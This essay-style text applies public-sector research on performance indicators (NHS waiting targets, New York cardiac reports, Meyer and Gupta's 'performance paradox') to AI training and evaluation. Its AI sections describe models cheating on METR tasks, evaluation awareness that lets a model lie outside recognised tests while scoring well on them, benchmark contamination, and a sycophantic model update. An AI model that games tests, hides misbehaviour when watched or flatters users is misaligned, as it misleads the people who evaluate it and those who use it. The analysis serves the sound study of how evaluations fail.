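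where $r(y)$ is the reward for the answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an untrained model uses four kinds of opening equally often. People find all four acceptable but slightly prefer the most familiar one, so it earns one point more than the others. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the familiar opening will appear 71% of the time after training. If the developer weakens the penalty by lowering $\beta$ to 0.2, it will appear 98% of the time, and a slight preference will have almost eliminated the other three.

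The result resembles convergence because familiar answers replace unusual ones, but training moves the model towards the highest reward rather than away from attention. If the people who compared the answers had preferred the strangest opening, the same training would have produced strange openings 98% of the time. A manager who wants to stay unnoticed would not try to win a prize for originality unless it was worth the trouble.

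The training does discourage standing out in one way, by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. But this penalty compares the model with its own past instead of with its peers, and in this example it protects variety. Loss of variety in a single model therefore only resembles convergence in Smith's sense. The explanation is closer to tunnel vision, because the reward scores one answer at a time and does not measure how much the answers differ from one another.

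Convergence is more plausible among AI companies, at least in theory. They have strong commercial reasons to come first on tests of ability, but a company may gain little from being the most cautious in the industry, and it may lose customers if its model refuses requests that others accept. If being the least cautious brings public criticism, the middle could look attractive, for much the same reasons as in the NHS. A study could test this by checking whether companies with unusually good safety scores later let them fall towards the average, after allowing for luck in the earlier scores.

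### When the work changes and the indicator does not

Hospitals can carry out many gynaecological operations as day cases, in which the patient goes home the same day. A high share of day cases used to be a good sign because it meant that fewer patients stayed overnight. Goddard and Smith point out that an indicator based on this share may discourage newer techniques that let doctors treat patients in an outpatient clinic without admitting them.

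Suppose a department admits 100 patients a year, 60 of them as day cases. A new technique would let it treat 30 of those 60 as outpatients. That would leave 70 admissions, 30 of them day cases, so the day-case rate would fall from 60% to 43%. The patients would be better off, but the department would look much worse. A manager who wanted to protect the rate would not adopt the technique.

This ossification can happen even if the indicator was well chosen at the start and nobody has tried to exploit it. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe how it can grow out of ordinary compliance. Staff learn which parts of the work their superiors care about and put all their effort there. Eventually it no longer matters whether the service could work better another way, as long as it appears efficient. Van Thiel and Leeuw mention British universities' complaints that the national quality agency's criteria were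 inflexible and concentrated on administration.

The evidence for ossification is weaker than the argument for it. Goddard and Smith present the gynaecology case as something that may happen, and ossification was the one item on Smith's list that the head teachers in Fitz-Gibbon's survey did not raise. It could be rare in schools, but it is also unusually hard to report, because a head teacher may never know about a teaching method that nobody tried.

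An outdated indicator can also mislead the controller even if it doesn't stop those measured from changing. In the 1990s, the Dutch police solved a falling percentage of crimes, although they arrested more offenders and the courts punished more. Van Thiel and Leeuw report an analysis that attributes this partly to more people committing crimes such as vandalism in groups. Arresting ten offenders solves 50 crimes if each committed five alone, but only 25 if each committed five with one of the others. Crime had also become more violent, and the indicator gave serious and minor offences equal weight.

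### How indicators wear out

An indicator may stop being useful even if the work stays the same. In 1994 the management researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that indicators tend to lose the ability to distinguish good performers from bad ones. Van Thiel and Leeuw summarise four ways this happens.

People may really improve until almost everyone does well, which Meyer and Gupta call positive learning. For example, variation in baseball batting averages fell during the twentieth century as players improved. In perverse learning, people discover how to raise the number without improving their performance. One of Smith's examples fits this. The NHS had promised that nobody would wait more than two years for an operation, but it counted the wait only from the first hospital consultation. Hospitals therefore postponed the consultation, which shortened the recorded wait without reducing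 the time patients actually waited.

Selection has a similar effect when an organisation replaces weak performers with stronger ones, as baseball teams did when they became better at choosing players. Finally, what Meyer and Gupta call suppression occurs when organisations ignore or hide differences that still exist. Some administrators in New York, for instance, wanted to report school test results in a form that would have made the schools harder to tell apart.

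Meyer (2003), in *The running down of performance measures*, explains that when people improve on a measure, the differences between them usually shrink, whether or not the underlying performance has improved too. Random error does not shrink with them, so rankings become less reliable. Suppose hospitals' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3. If you pick two hospitals at random, the better one will have the higher measured score 91% of the time. If all the hospitals improve until their true scores have a standard deviation of only 2, this falls to 69%, although a league table would look as precise as before.

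Loss of discrimination can be a good sign. A safety indicator may no longer separate hospitals because all of them have become safe. But Meyer thinks it is difficult to tell real improvement from artificial improvement, because the performance that people ultimately want lies in the future. When every school reports a 98% success rate, the schools may all be excellent, or they may all have found the same way to inflate the figure.

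Controllers respond by introducing new indicators, preferably ones that measure something the old ones did not. Meyer and Gupta's "performance paradox" partly refers to this cycle, in which organisations keep replacing worn-out measures with weakly correlated ones. Replacing measures often can make them less informative. In *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002), Meyer gives the example of a charity's fundraising thermometer, which is a good guide to the final total because the organisers can compare it with the same date last year, but that comparison may no longer help if they suddenly double the goal. Goddard and Smith make the same point about the NHS, where constant revision would disrupt data collection and make it hard to follow changes over time. An indicator has to stay the same long enough to be informative, and during that time people learn how to do well on it.

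This running down is a different problem from ossification, but the two can reinforce each other. If a controller keeps rewarding an indicator on which everybody scores 98%, managers will spend their time protecting the last few points. That may leave them without the time or incentive to try something the indicator does not measure.

### Worn-out tests for AI

AI developers compare their models on fixed sets of test questions, which can quickly stop being useful. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects. OpenAI helped produce it in 2024 as a more reliable version of an earlier test, and developers used it widely. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability and stopped supporting it.

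OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 often-failed tasks it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that remembered the official solution might therefore pass tasks that a good programmer could fail. As scores approached the top of the scale, the remaining differences between models would increasingly depend on such tasks.

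Most of Meyer and Gupta's explanation fits this case. Models had become much better at programming, which is positive learning, while the leaked problems let scores rise without a matching gain in skill. Selection may have contributed too, since developers tend to release their best models. One difference is that the faulty tests had been there from the start. They mattered less when models also failed most of the sound tasks, so the improvement exposed a defect and also made the measure less informative.

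It is hard to find an equally well-documented case for an alignment metric. The closest is the evaluation awareness that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported, because a test of good behaviour becomes less informative when models can recognise it. Suppose one model is always honest and another lies in 40% of the situations it does not recognise as tests. If the second model recognises 95% of the test questions and answers those honestly, it will lie on only 2% of the test. It would score 98%, compared with 100% for the honest model, even though it lies in 40% of ordinary conversations.

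Alignment tests may also stay in use longer than capability tests after they stop distinguishing between models. When every model scores 100% on a programming test, developers conclude that the test is too easy and look for harder problems. They have less reason to question a score of 100% on an honesty test, because that is the result they were hoping for.

Worn-out AI tests closely match Meyer and Gupta's account when they measure ability. Alignment tests probably match it too, but this is poorly documented. Ossification as Smith meant it is a further step, in which a developer keeps improving its score on an old test and passes over a better design that would lower that score. When OpenAI withdrew from SWE-bench Verified, it was a controller abandoning an indicator. This is evidence of the problem that leads to ossification, but not of ossification itself.

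## Who misreads the figures, and did targets do more good than harm?

Misinterpretation is the one pattern on Smith's list in which the error lies with the reader. A league table can place two equally good hospitals far apart even though neither has manipulated anything, and a minister, journalist or patient who takes the gap for a difference in care has misread it. Goddard and colleagues warned in 1998 that the analysis of NHS performance data was still in its infancy, and that influences outside the NHS's control, such as local deprivation, could change the figures a great deal. A government can misread the results of its own targets in a similar way, which makes it hard to say whether targets helped.

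### One hundred identical hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals each carry out 200 operations a year, and every patient in every hospital has a 5% chance of dying. Each hospital should expect ten deaths, but most will have a few more or a few less. The standard error, which measures how far a rate typically strays from its true value by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 0.015,$$

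or 1.5 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true value, so about five of the 100 hospitals will fall outside the range from 2% to 8% by luck. The worst will probably report a rate of about 9% and the best about 1.5%. A newspaper could truthfully print that patients died six times as often at the bottom hospital as at the top one, although a patient would be equally safe at either.

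The error can also make a useless policy look effective. If the controller replaces the chief executives of the five hospitals with the highest rates, those hospitals will probably be back near 5% the next year, and she will think the dismissals worked.

Bird and colleagues advise working out the range of true death rates that a surgical team's data are consistent with, and checking whether the target falls inside it, rather than comparing the team's observed rate directly with the target. The smaller the group, the wider this range. In one of their examples, a government wants at least 75% of pupils to reach a literacy standard, and applies the same target to the whole country (about 600,000 pupils) and to a single class of 30. To be 99% confident that her class will reach 75%, a teacher needs pupils whose expected pass rate is close to 90%.

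They also object to a target that requires each year's result to beat the better of the last target and the last result. Suppose a hospital's true performance never changes and its figures vary only by chance. Its chance of beating all its earlier results is 1 in 2 in the second year, 1 in 3 in the third and 1 in 4 in the fourth. The chance that it meets the target all three times is 1 in 24, and its manager will eventually have to explain an apparent decline in performance.

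### Sicker patients

Some differences between hospitals are real but have nothing to do with the quality of care. Hospitals differ in their case mix, the statistical term for the kinds of patients they treat. In this invented example, hospital A takes most of the difficult cases.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 12 deaths among 150 (8%) | 5 deaths among 50 (10%) |
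| Low-risk patients | 1 death among 50 (2%) | 6 deaths among 150 (4%) |
| All patients | 13 deaths among 200 (6.5%) | 11 deaths among 200 (5.5%) |

Hospital A does better with both kinds of patients but has the higher overall death rate. If each hospital had treated equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients with the same success, A's rate would have been 5% and B's 7%. (With so few deaths, luck could account for these differences too.)

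Adjusting for case mix means deciding which differences between patients to allow for. Bird and colleagues think the adjustment should use only features outside the assessed organisation's control, but it is often hard to establish which features those are. For example, patients generally do better with a well-matched donor kidney, but some transplant units are more willing than others to offer a patient a poorer match instead of a long wait. Adjusting for the match would therefore excuse the results of the unit's own decision.

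### New York's heart surgeons

New York began reporting deaths after heart surgery in 1989, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*. The system was meant to solve the case-mix problem by assessing hospitals and surgeons independently of how ill their patients were. In 1996 Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono pointed to a notable decline in risk-adjusted mortality since the scheme began.

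A common way to calculate a risk-adjusted rate is

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{actual deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}} \times \text{average rate},$$

where the expected deaths depend on each patient's recorded age, illnesses and other risk factors. Suppose a hospital has ten deaths among 200 patients, its records imply ten expected deaths, and the average rate is 5%. Its adjusted rate is then 5%. The next year it has the same number of deaths among similar patients, but its staff record lung disease and diabetes more thoroughly. If the old formula now predicts 12.5 deaths, the adjusted rate falls to 4%, although just as many patients died.

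Green and Wintfeld argued in 1995 that something like this might explain much of New York's improvement, because hospitals had begun to report more risk factors. Staff may have done so without lying, by recording conditions they had previously left out. But the hospitals controlled the records used to calculate expected deaths, so those records alone gave the state only circular evidence that surgery had become safer, as in the case for the Patient's Charter.

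A comparison with places that published nothing avoids part of this problem. In *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997) compared mortality after bypass operations in Massachusetts in 1990, 1992 and 1994, when the state had no statewide reporting of results, with the declines reported from New York and northern New England. According to Goddard and colleagues' summary, Massachusetts had improved by a similar amount. Better surgery everywhere could therefore have produced much of the decline that New York credited to its reports.

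However, one comparison state is a weak basis for ruling out any effect, and a wider comparison had a different result. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* describes a later study of patients aged 65 or older, which found that results in New York had improved significantly faster than the national average. Deaths nationwide fell by 19%, and by 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state. The researchers cautioned that the study covered only older patients and ended in 1992.

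If the reports saved lives, they probably didn't do it by sending patients to better surgeons. According to *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, market share did not change after good or bad results. But surgeons with the highest patient death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Their departure could have made surgery safer on average even if no surgeon improved. Some of those who left may have been unlucky rather than bad, especially if they did few operations.

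New York's reports plausibly did some good, but the dispute leaves the size of the benefit unknown. The decline in the published rate overstates the benefit if hospitals recorded more risk factors, and a decline that also happened elsewhere should not be credited to the reports.

### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

English hospital targets offer a better test, because Scotland had the same kind of health service but not the same regime. In 2000 the English government set a maximum wait of 18 months for inpatient treatment by March 2001, and planned to reduce it in stages to six months by 2005. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospitals did badly, and hospitals that did well gained more autonomy. Scotland kept a looser 12-month guarantee, did not publish waiting times for each hospital, and had no comparable penalties.

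Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the share of people on each country's list who had waited more than six, nine or twelve months. They used quarterly figures from 1997/98 to 2003/04, leaving out 1999/2000, when Scotland took over its own health policy. Their estimate of the effect was

$$(E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}),$$

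where $E$ and $S$ are the English and Scottish shares. If long waits fell from 30% to 22% in England and from 20% to 18% in Scotland, for example, the estimate would be a fall of 6 points. Subtracting the Scottish change removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique.

The published waiting figures for Scotland and England were not comparable, so anyone who took them at face value would have misread them. Scotland excluded patients who had deferred treatment, those whose treatment had low clinical priority, and those covered by various other exceptions. In December 2002 this removed about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting. Scotland therefore appeared to have almost nobody waiting more than a year and fewer waits over six months than England. Counting the excluded patients shows that Scotland had missed its target and that, from March 2000, a larger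 share of its patients than of England's had waited over six months.

Propper and colleagues could not make the two countries' lists match exactly, so they repeated the analysis with three sets of data: the Scottish list without the excluded patients, the same list with them, and records of patients whom hospitals had admitted. The first and third gave very similar results.

| Length of wait | Extra fall in England | Size relative to June 1997 |
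|---|---|---|
| Over 6 months | 6 points | about 20% |
| Over 9 months | 4 points | about 35% |
| Over 12 months | 2 to 3 points | about 60% |

Including the excluded patients made the apparent effect larger, up to 9 points for waits over six months. When Propper and colleagues allowed separately for health spending, staff numbers and population death rates, the estimates shrank but remained statistically significant. They also found no significant difference between the two countries' trends before the policies diverged. Part of the gap opened because Scottish waits grew longer in 2001 and 2002, at least in the two datasets that included the excluded patients.

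The benefit was worth less than the political attention might suggest. Propper and colleagues estimated that patients spent about 580,000 fewer months a year waiting beyond the six-month mark. They valued each month at roughly £100, a figure from earlier research, which put the benefit at £58 million a year, or about 0.1% of the NHS budget. They regarded this as a minimum because it left out any benefit to people who waited less than six months.

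The study compares only two countries, so something else that happened in one of them could have affected the result. The English policy also combined targets, penalties and closer attention to individual hospitals, and the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. The finding that waits became shorter is well supported, but Propper and colleagues say they could not detect unintended consequences with their data, so this research alone cannot show what hospitals gave up to shorten waits.

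They returned to the comparison in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010). OHE (2016), a health economics research organisation, reports that they found no harm to the quality of care as measured by deaths and readmissions. Hauck and Street compared three English hospital trusts with one in Wales, close to the border, after Wales had abandoned its waiting-time targets. Death rates rose in the Welsh trust, which gives no sign that the stricter English regime was causing deaths, though four trusts is a very small sample.

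The evidence on quality was mixed. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes research on the waiting-time targets which found that more patients returned to hospital within 28 days, but that patients also reported larger improvements in their health. These results are hard to combine into a single judgement of quality, because a patient who needs a second admission may still be glad to have had the operation earlier.

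### The four-hour target in emergency departments

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading of Smith's list concerns another English target, which required emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. They looked for two kinds of side effect. One was effort substitution, in which staff put less effort into unmeasured work. The other was what they called gaming, meaning anything that made performance look better than it was. (In the terms used here, that covers measure fixation and misrepresentation, but not Smith's narrower sense of gaming.)

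The researchers found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the side effects that critics had predicted. This carries more weight than a handful of interviews because the incentives were strong, the researchers looked for those specific side effects, and nobody had picked the hospitals for being interesting. If tunnel vision and manipulation always cancelled out the benefits of a target, one would expect to see it here.

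Kelman and Friedman's statistical search can miss harm in work that nobody records, which is where tunnel vision causes most of its damage. It can also miss behaviour that occurs in only a few hospitals or that critics did not predict. Their study is therefore good evidence that there were no large, widespread side effects of the predicted kinds, but weaker evidence that no patients were worse off.

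Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found distorted decisions in individual patient records from April 2011 to March 2013. By then the target was for 95% of emergency patients to stay no longer than four hours. In 2011/12 a hospital that missed it in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed longer, while the average payment for treating an emergency patient was $140. Computer systems tracked every patient's time, and a medical student described names lighting up after three hours and managers appearing soon afterwards. But a nurse remembered that before the target existed, people lay on trolleys for 12 hours.

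Gruber and colleagues had no waiting-time data from before the target, so they worked from the large spike in departures just before four hours, much as the ambulance inspectors had done at 8 minutes. They concluded that the target had cut the average wait of the patients it affected by 19 minutes, or 8%.

Estimating the effect on deaths was harder, because patients who stay longer may also be sicker. Suppose that without a target, 1,000 patients would leave just before four hours, and 20 of them would die within 30 days. The target moves another 3,000 patients into that period, 90 of whom would have died if they had left later. If leaving sooner makes no difference to survival, 110 of the 4,000 patients will die, a rate of 2.75%. The actual death rate should be compared with this figure. Comparing it with the original 2% could wrongly suggest that the target was killing people. If 95 patients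 die instead of 110, the target has reduced deaths by about 14%.

That is also the actual estimate for 30-day mortality among the affected patients. By one year the reduction was 3%, mainly because more patients had died by then anyway. The calculation depends on the assumption that staff did not use patients' health to decide which late ones to hurry. Gruber and colleagues tested this and found that the hurried patients resembled the others on several recorded characteristics, but unrecorded differences could still have affected the result.

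Staff also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to hospital. Many of these extra admissions seem to have served only to end the measured wait. They involved little additional treatment, yet government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5%. This is measure fixation, and it happened under the same target that apparently saved lives. Deaths fell more among groups of patients whose waits had fallen more, but not among groups with more extra admissions. In an article on VoxEU, the researchers therefore attribute the benefit to faster care, although they warn that this comparison between groups does not establish cause.

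Their method measures the incentive's effect in departments that had already reorganised around it. It can't show what the reorganisation itself achieved, or whether the staff and money would have saved more lives elsewhere in the hospital.

New Zealand used a similar target of six hours, with milder incentives. It published the results and put informal pressure on managers but, unlike England, did not attach large payments or threaten dismissals. Hamblin and Shuker report that, even with these weaker penalties, Tenbensel and colleagues found manipulation in at least four district health boards. Staff moved patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, or stopped the clock for patients who were still in the department. The same research also recognised real early improvement despite the manipulation. A 2017 article by Michael Ardagh associated the target with lower mortality and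 greater efficiency, but this association does not show how much the target contributed.

### Averages and disasters

A national average can improve while one hospital trust fails badly. Suppose there are 155 trusts of equal size, and deaths fall by 1% in 154 of them but rise by 50% in the last. Total deaths still fall by about 0.7%. A researcher who looked only at the total would correctly report an improvement but miss the failing trust.

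Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, resembled that last example. Franco-Santos and Otley (2018), in *Reviewing and theorizing the unintended consequences of performance management systems*, cite Robert Francis's public inquiry into the failures there. The inquiry found that senior staff had relied too heavily on the trust's performance system, and that a culture of meeting targets had contributed to the neglect of patients and high mortality. The review lists an "illusion of control" among the most prominent unintended consequences, which is close to Smith's misinterpretation. Executives who see good numbers may stop asking what is happening on the wards.

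Franco-Santos and Otley say that such outcomes are not rare, but their review cannot show how common they are, because they chose studies for their evidence about harmful consequences. The evaluations of English waiting times do cover whole countries or nearly all hospitals, but they measure only a few outcomes, and none of them would have detected the lost eyesight in Bristol.

Still, the evidence suggests that the targets for hospital waits in England in the 2000s did more good than harm. Waits fell by more than in Scotland, deaths did not rise in the studies that checked, and faster emergency care probably prevented some deaths. The main doubt is whether the targets caused harm that nobody measured. The conclusion may not hold for targets in general. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, suggest that targets may work where there is wide agreement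 that performance needs to improve. Few people defended waits of 18 months, and a shorter wait is usually a benefit in itself. A target for something like good teaching lacks both that agreement and a measure that is valuable in itself.

### How do people misread AI scores?

Chance affects an AI model's test scores in the same way it affects a hospital's figures. If one model answers 190 of 200 questions honestly and another 194, their scores are 95% and 97%. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the second model may be no more honest than the first. The questions are also a kind of case mix. Since o3's rate of cheating depended heavily on METR's choice of tasks, two developers who used different tasks could not sensibly compare their rates.

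How the evaluator counts an attempt can change a result far more than chance does. One of METR's main measures is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

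Such a large difference is possible because the horizon comes from a curve. In a simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $k$ controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Take $k = 0.6$ and suppose, with invented figures, that a model honestly completes 55% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is then about 11 hours. If successful cheating raises the figure to 89%, the horizon becomes about 260 hours, even though nobody has given the model a task anywhere near that long. METR had already said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it did not regard either of the June figures as robust.

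The lower figure, 11.3 hours, is more useful for deciding what work to give the model, because a user gains nothing from a task completed by cheating. But it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. A headline has room for only one of the two numbers, and quoting either without the scoring rule would be a misreading.

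Readers can also mistake general ability for safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined many language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability. Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with this measure, so a developer could present an ordinary increase in capability as progress on safety.

The problem resembles the one in New York, where part of the improvement might have happened without the reports. Suppose a developer's old model scores 70% on a truthfulness test and its new one scores 82%. If models as capable as the new one typically score 80%, greater capability could explain 10 of the 12 points. Those 10 points may still benefit users, because a model that knows more has fewer false beliefs to repeat, but they are poor evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded.

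That finding describes the models and benchmarks of 2024 and may not hold for later ones. Since then, researchers have made more use of tests on which ability gives a model no automatic advantage. On ImpossibleBench, better programming skill may help a model find a way to cheat. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 also showed that a model can do well on general tests while becoming less frank. If more capable models are better at recognising tests (evaluation awareness), safety scores could rise with capability even if ordinary behaviour stayed the same.

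Misinterpretation is much the same in AI as in public services, because people read the figures in both and make the same mistakes about luck, comparison and scoring rules. Developers do have one advantage over the English health ministry, which had to rely on Scotland to learn what might have happened without its targets. They can train the same model with and without a particular alignment metric and compare the results, as Liang and colleagues did on a small scale with their shopping chatbots. They still need a held-out measure for the comparison, such as whether the customers ended up with a suitable television.

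## Which remedies help, and does adding more measures protect?

Smith wanted controllers to improve indicator schemes rather than abandon them, and in 1995 he offered ten strategies for doing so. As Goddard and colleagues summarise them, four suit almost any scheme: involving staff at all levels in its design; using the indicators flexibly and never as the only means of control; trying to quantify every objective, however elusive; and keeping the scheme under constant review. Measuring clients' satisfaction, having experts interpret the figures and auditing the data matter most where objectives are vague and output is hard to measure. The last three strategies each address one problem. Long-term careers for staff counter myopia, a small number of indicators reduces misinterpretation, and benchmarks that don't depend on an organisation's past results counter gaming.

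Two of these strategies conflict, because a controller who quantifies every objective will end up with many indicators, not a few. AI developers face the same choice whenever a model does well on their metrics but badly on something else, and the obvious response is to add another metric.

### What each technique helps and harms

In 2001 Goddard and Smith added an eleventh technique, year-on-year targets, and judged whether each technique would help with or worsen each of their nine patterns. The table shows the number of judgements of each kind.

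| Technique | Patterns helped | Patterns harmed | Example of a problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involve staff at all levels | 9 | 0 | Measure fixation |
| Use indicators flexibly, not as the only control | 9 | 0 | Misinterpretation |
| Keep the scheme under constant review | 7 | 0 | Ossification |
| Quantify every objective | 6 | 1 | Tunnel vision |
| Have experts interpret the figures | 5 | 0 | Misinterpretation |
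| Audit the data | 3 | 0 | Misrepresentation |
| Measure patient satisfaction | 3 | 3 | Poor care that other indicators miss |
| Encourage long-term careers | 2 | 1 | Myopia |
| Set year-on-year targets | 1 | 1 | Complacency |
| Use benchmarks independent of past results | 1 | 0 | Gaming |
| Keep the number of indicators small | 1 | 4 | Misinterpretation |

These are the opinions of two experienced researchers, not measured effects, and a plus sign could stand for a large benefit or a trivial one. The table also omits the possible drawbacks of each technique. A controller who treated indicators only as a reason to investigate would probably avoid most of the nine patterns, but waiting times in English hospitals fell under a regime that threatened managers' jobs, so a more flexible approach may improve performance less.

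Involving staff is easier to recommend. Emergency department nurses could have told the government what a five-minute target would lead to. Goddard and Smith also mention a scheme in which clinicians from 26 intensive care units collected and shared data on their patients' outcomes, which produced useful results after top-down attempts had failed. Goddard and colleagues argue that everyone who records the data, including the most junior staff, has to find the measure reasonable, because a chief executive can forbid manipulation but cannot make a doctor take care over a form he thinks is pointless.

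Some remedies replace one problem with another. Year-on-year targets discourage complacency but create the ratchet. A controller can counter myopia by measuring work that should bring later benefits, such as the number of people screened for a disease, rather than waiting for deaths to fall. But staff can then pursue the screening figure for its own sake. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy cite a study in which cancer screening targets tended to lead doctors to screen patients unnecessarily, even when there was a medical reason not to.

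On a simple count, quantifying everything does much better than keeping indicators few. The case for few indicators rests largely on drawbacks that the table does not show. Each new indicator adds data to collect and check, and time spent guessing which indicator really matters.

### What happens to the last unmeasured task?

In the two-task example, a bonus for basic skills drew a teacher away from teaching independent thinking. Adding a third task shows what happens when the controller notices some neglected work and starts to measure that too.

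Let the tasks be arithmetic, reading and independent thinking, and suppose that tests can measure only the first two. The costs are the same as before, so work on any task makes work on the others more tiring, and the teacher still values each unit of effort at 1 without any pay. For each task $i$ she chooses her effort so that

$$e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{effort on the other two tasks}) = 1 + b_i,$$

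where $b_i$ is the bonus for that task. The last two columns of the table give the value of her teaching, first if all three tasks matter equally ($e_1e_2e_3$) and then if independent thinking matters more ($e_1e_2e_3^2$).

| Bonus | Arithmetic | Reading | Independent thinking | Value, equal importance | Value, thinking more important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
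| 0.25 for arithmetic | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.123 | 0.046 |
| 0.25 each for arithmetic and reading | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| 0.125 each for arithmetic and reading | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.146 | 0.055 |

The second measure raises effort on reading, but effort on independent thinking falls from 0.375 to 0.25, half its level before any bonuses. If all three tasks matter equally, pupils are better off with two measures than with one. If independent thinking matters more, they are worse off with two than with one, and best off with none.

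The bottom row suggests a better way to add a measure. For a total bonus $B$ of up to 1, effort on the unmeasured task is

$$e_3 = \frac{1 - B}{2},$$

so the damage depends on the total strength of the incentives, however many measures share it. A controller who splits the original bonus between two tasks corrects the neglect of reading at no further cost to independent thinking. In practice, a new indicator usually arrives with new rewards and penalties of its own.

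Manheim makes a similar case for diversifying measures. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art, science and sport count for nothing. Adding even a crude measure, such as hours of art lessons, would reduce the pressure to abolish them. But he warns that more measures achieve little if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects does not stop cheating in tests, and it takes up more lesson time.

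Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed a different remedy, dividing the jobs so that one employee gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest, with weak ones. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, object that a single action often affects several goals. A lecturer who encourages discussion may help her students work through a problem but also lose track of the lesson, and no division of labour can assign those two effects to different people.

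### When every goal can block a change

Ethiraj and Levinthal studied what happens in an organisation with many goals when each decision affects all of them. The economist Michael Jensen had argued that a manager told to maximise several goals cannot make reasoned decisions. Yet Meyer had found that companies commonly had 50 or 60 top-level measures.

In their simulations, a company makes 24 yes-or-no decisions. Each choice contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to each goal, and performance on a goal is the average of the 24 contributions, so it starts at about 0.5. In each of 250 periods, the company tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if performance doesn't fall on any goal.

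With one goal, performance rose to about 0.66. With two it reached only about 0.58, and with eight it did not improve at all.

A short calculation explains these results for the simplest version, in which the decisions do not affect one another. A reversal has an even chance of improving any one goal, so the chance that it improves all $G$ goals is $1/2^G$. The better of two random contributions averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3, so a successful reversal gains 1/3 on that decision. Final performance should therefore be about

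$$0.5 + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2^G},$$

or 0.67 with one goal, 0.58 with two and 0.50 with eight. Good changes still exist when there are eight goals, but nearly all of them harm at least one goal, and the rule rejects them.

Ethiraj and Levinthal tried three ways to escape this paralysis in a company whose decisions did affect one another. The whole company could pursue a single goal and ignore the rest, each department could pursue its own goals, or the company could pursue one goal at a time, switching periodically. All three raised average performance across the full set of goals. With eight goals, dividing them among four departments worked best, because some department was pursuing each goal. This division deliberately encourages suboptimization, and its advantage shrank as the departments became more dependent on one another.

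Changing the goal periodically also had a drawback. Average performance dropped sharply after each change, as the company lost some of its gains on the previous goal. When goals changed too often, the company had no time to make much progress on any of them.

These results depend on the assumption that managers cannot trade one goal off against another. Ethiraj and Levinthal accept that the problem would be trivial if managers could add all the effects into one number. They defend the assumption with evidence that people struggle to make such trade-offs even with money, dividing it into separate mental budgets for food, clothes and entertainment.

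AI training does that when it uses a weighted reward, so a model in training should not freeze in this way, but the people who approve new models might. A developer might release a new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on eight tests. If a typical change is as likely to lower each score as to raise it, and the scores move independently, only one change in 256 will pass. The developer might keep this rule for a few tests of serious danger, but it would have to tolerate small losses on the others.

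Adding the goals together brings back the problem of choosing weights. Jacobs, Goddard and Smith, quoted by McGinnes and Muthu Elandy, found that subtle changes to the weighting in hospital league tables could move some hospitals almost half the length of the table. According to Martin, Ridgway had found harmful consequences from single measures, several separate measures and composites alike.

### Choosing a model by several scores

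More measures are most clearly useful for selection, where the main problem is error and averaging reduces it. Take 100 candidate models whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0, and a test whose error also has a standard deviation of 1. If a developer could see true quality directly, the best of the 100 would be expected to score 2.51. With $k$ tests whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the expected true quality of the candidate with the highest average score is

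$$\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1 + v}}, \qquad v = \frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the error that remains after averaging.

| Basis for selection | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Average of five tests, independent errors | 2.75 | 2.29 |
| Average of five tests, errors correlated at 0.5 | 3.17 | 1.98 |

Five tests with independent errors raise the winner's expected quality most of the way from 1.77 to the ideal of 2.51. If the errors are correlated at 0.5, five tests give less than half of that improvement, and adding more hardly helps. Even an unlimited number would raise expected quality only to 2.05, the same as two independent tests.

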